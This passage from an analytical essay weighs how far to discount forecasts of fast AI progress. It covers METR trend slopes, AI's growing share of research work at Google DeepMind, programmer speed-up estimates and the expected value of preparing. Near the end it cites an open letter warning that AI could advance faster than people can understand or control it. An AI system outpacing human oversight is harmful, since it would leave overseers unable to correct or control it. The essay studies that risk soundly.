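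The best reason for a smaller discount is that the estimated slope of METR's trend is now fairly accurate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the set of tasks, which changed the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. That is a difference of 0.2 in natural log, compared with the noise of 0.5 in the worked example. With noise of 0.2, a claimed doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 4.1 months after the discount, instead of 7.2. However, the two sets of tasks overlapped, so an entirely new set might change the slope by more. Even a precise slope can't show that growth will continue.

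AI is also largely software, and the fastest-improving domains in the patent survey all involve software. This supports using a faster reference class, though not for all AI progress, since growth in training compute depends on chips, power and money.

The trends have mostly held or sped up since people started extrapolating them. In the early 2020s, Tom Davidson's model of AI progress predicted that AI able to do almost everything would arrive in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and the AI Futures Project says updating the model moves that date up to the late 2020s or early 2030s. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two, but eleven months later METR's figures showed no sign of one.

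The group also credits much older forecasts that compared computers with the brain. Since 1999, Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001, Shane Legg has given it a 50% chance by 2028. Those dates look far more plausible now than they did to most people at the time. But Hans Moravec used the same approach and predicted 2010, which he later changed to 2040. People are more likely to remember the method's good forecasts than its bad ones.

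### AI that does AI research

Past technologies rarely took over the work of improving themselves. If AI can, its progress could speed up even as budgets stop growing. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when each generation of AI helps build a better one.

Google's evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) concluded in October that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating parts of the work, with people still involved. That month, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that development was accelerating and that models had begun to help build their successors, according to 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026).

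On November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing abilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also cites figures from the safety report. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

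Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the speed-up, and *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) points out that he did not claim the process runs on its own. The interview linked self-improvement to a faster launch schedule, with four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. The four models were variants in one family, so their launch dates are a poor measure of research speed. The October report is better evidence because it addressed the rate of progress directly, but it could not cover the weeks that followed.

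AI can write most of a lab's code without speeding up its research much. Suppose programming takes 40% of a research project's time and AI makes it four times as fast. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7 of the original time, so it runs 1.43 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the project would run only 1.67 times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for results. If half of AI progress comes from extra compute, which faster research doesn't provide, research that runs 1.43 times as fast makes total progress about 1.2 times as fast. A doubling time of 3.6 months would shorten to about three months.

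Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers vary too much to establish the true figure. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speed-up. The AI Futures Project's simple forecast assumes that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months until programmers work 20 times as fast.

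| Speed-up in mid-2026 | Gain | Time to a 20-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | 0.04 | 44 months |
| 1.2 times | 0.2 | 33 months |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 1 | 21 months |
| 4 times | 3 | 13 months |

Anthropic's surveys imply even faster growth, from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months, so the gain above onefold doubled about every two months. But the earlier figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of its coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean from a different survey. The group considered two months too fast and used longer doubling times.

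Self-improvement also has to overcome diminishing returns, because each further improvement takes more work as researchers use up the easier ideas. In the December 2025 model's central case, AI's ability to choose good experiments could not sustain an acceleration on its own. Each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, so the total time for successive doublings would grow without limit. In 38% of the simulations, however, doublings got shorter. In the rest, progress could still speed up because the model also includes growth in compute.

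The current trend already includes whatever help AI gives. A forecaster who takes the 3.6-month doubling time and then adds the full effect of AI's help with research counts that help twice. Only further increases in AI's contribution can shorten the doubling time. The AI Futures Project made a related mistake in an earlier model, which treated present progress as if people had achieved it without AI. It corrected the mistake in mid-2026.

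### Are other technologies a fair comparison?

Critics of reference classes argue that averages from batteries, disks and blast furnaces are weak evidence about a technology that might automate research. The AI Futures Project makes a limited version of this argument. It accepts that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually plateaued, but thinks AI could be the exception because in principle it can do everything. The project therefore prefers to model the causes of AI progress rather than simply average past cases.

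Such a model can include things that a reference class can't, such as a shortage of chips or a growing number of AI researchers. But each cause has to be given a number, and many of those numbers are guesses. titotal's main objection was that extra parameters that can't be tested against data make a model look more rigorous without making it more accurate. The group's own corrections support this. Changes to its model moved the forecast by three to five years, more than the evidence from the intervening months did.

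The argument that AI is unique because it can help improve itself is weaker than it first appears. Computers have helped engineers design chips for decades, and progress in chips still slowed. Computers did only part of the design work, though, and the argument for AI depends on automating nearly all the work of improving it. Until that happens, AI is closer to earlier technologies that helped improve themselves.

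Asking experts doesn't avoid the problem. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation of every occupation. The two questions describe similar achievements, yet the answers are 69 years apart.

Both sides use reference classes. The AI Futures Project's rule that trends continue for about as long as they have already lasted comes from experience with other trends, and the group says it would not confidently extrapolate METR's trend for thirty years. The two sides disagree mostly about how much weight to give the reference class. In the formula for discounting a rate, the class of all technologies gets 22% of the weight if the noise is 0.5 and 4% if it is 0.2. As direct measurements improve, the reference class should matter less for estimating the current rate. It remains useful for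 judging how long that rate will last, because data on past growth cannot show when the growth will end.

### The cost of discounting too much

Discounting a claim of fast progress too little leads people to prepare for growth that doesn't happen, which is how fiber builders wasted tens of billions of dollars in the 1990s. Discounting it too much may leave them unprepared when progress is fast. Official solar forecasts were too low for years, and forecasters who knew about the recent speed-up in AI still underestimated time horizons in 2026.

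With AI, the second mistake could be harder to undo. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprints a 2026 open letter warning that AI might advance faster than people can understand or control it. The letter says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. It argues that governments and companies may need a way to gain time for security measures and oversight, which can't be set up quickly.

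Preparing is worthwhile when the chance of needing it, multiplied by the loss from being unprepared, exceeds the cost of preparing. If that loss is ten times the cost, any chance above 10% is enough. Suppose a forecaster gives 75% weight to the largest discount in the worked example, under which there is almost no chance of a working-year horizon in real work before 2030, and 25% to the version with noise of 0.2, under which the chance is 52%. The combined chance is 13%, enough to justify preparing, even though the median date of the combined forecast is 2034.

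Precautions differ in how their drawbacks compare with the harm they could prevent. Outside testing and better security cost little compared with the damage from a serious accident. A long halt to AI development would also delay the technology's benefits, so justifying it would take a higher probability of such an accident.
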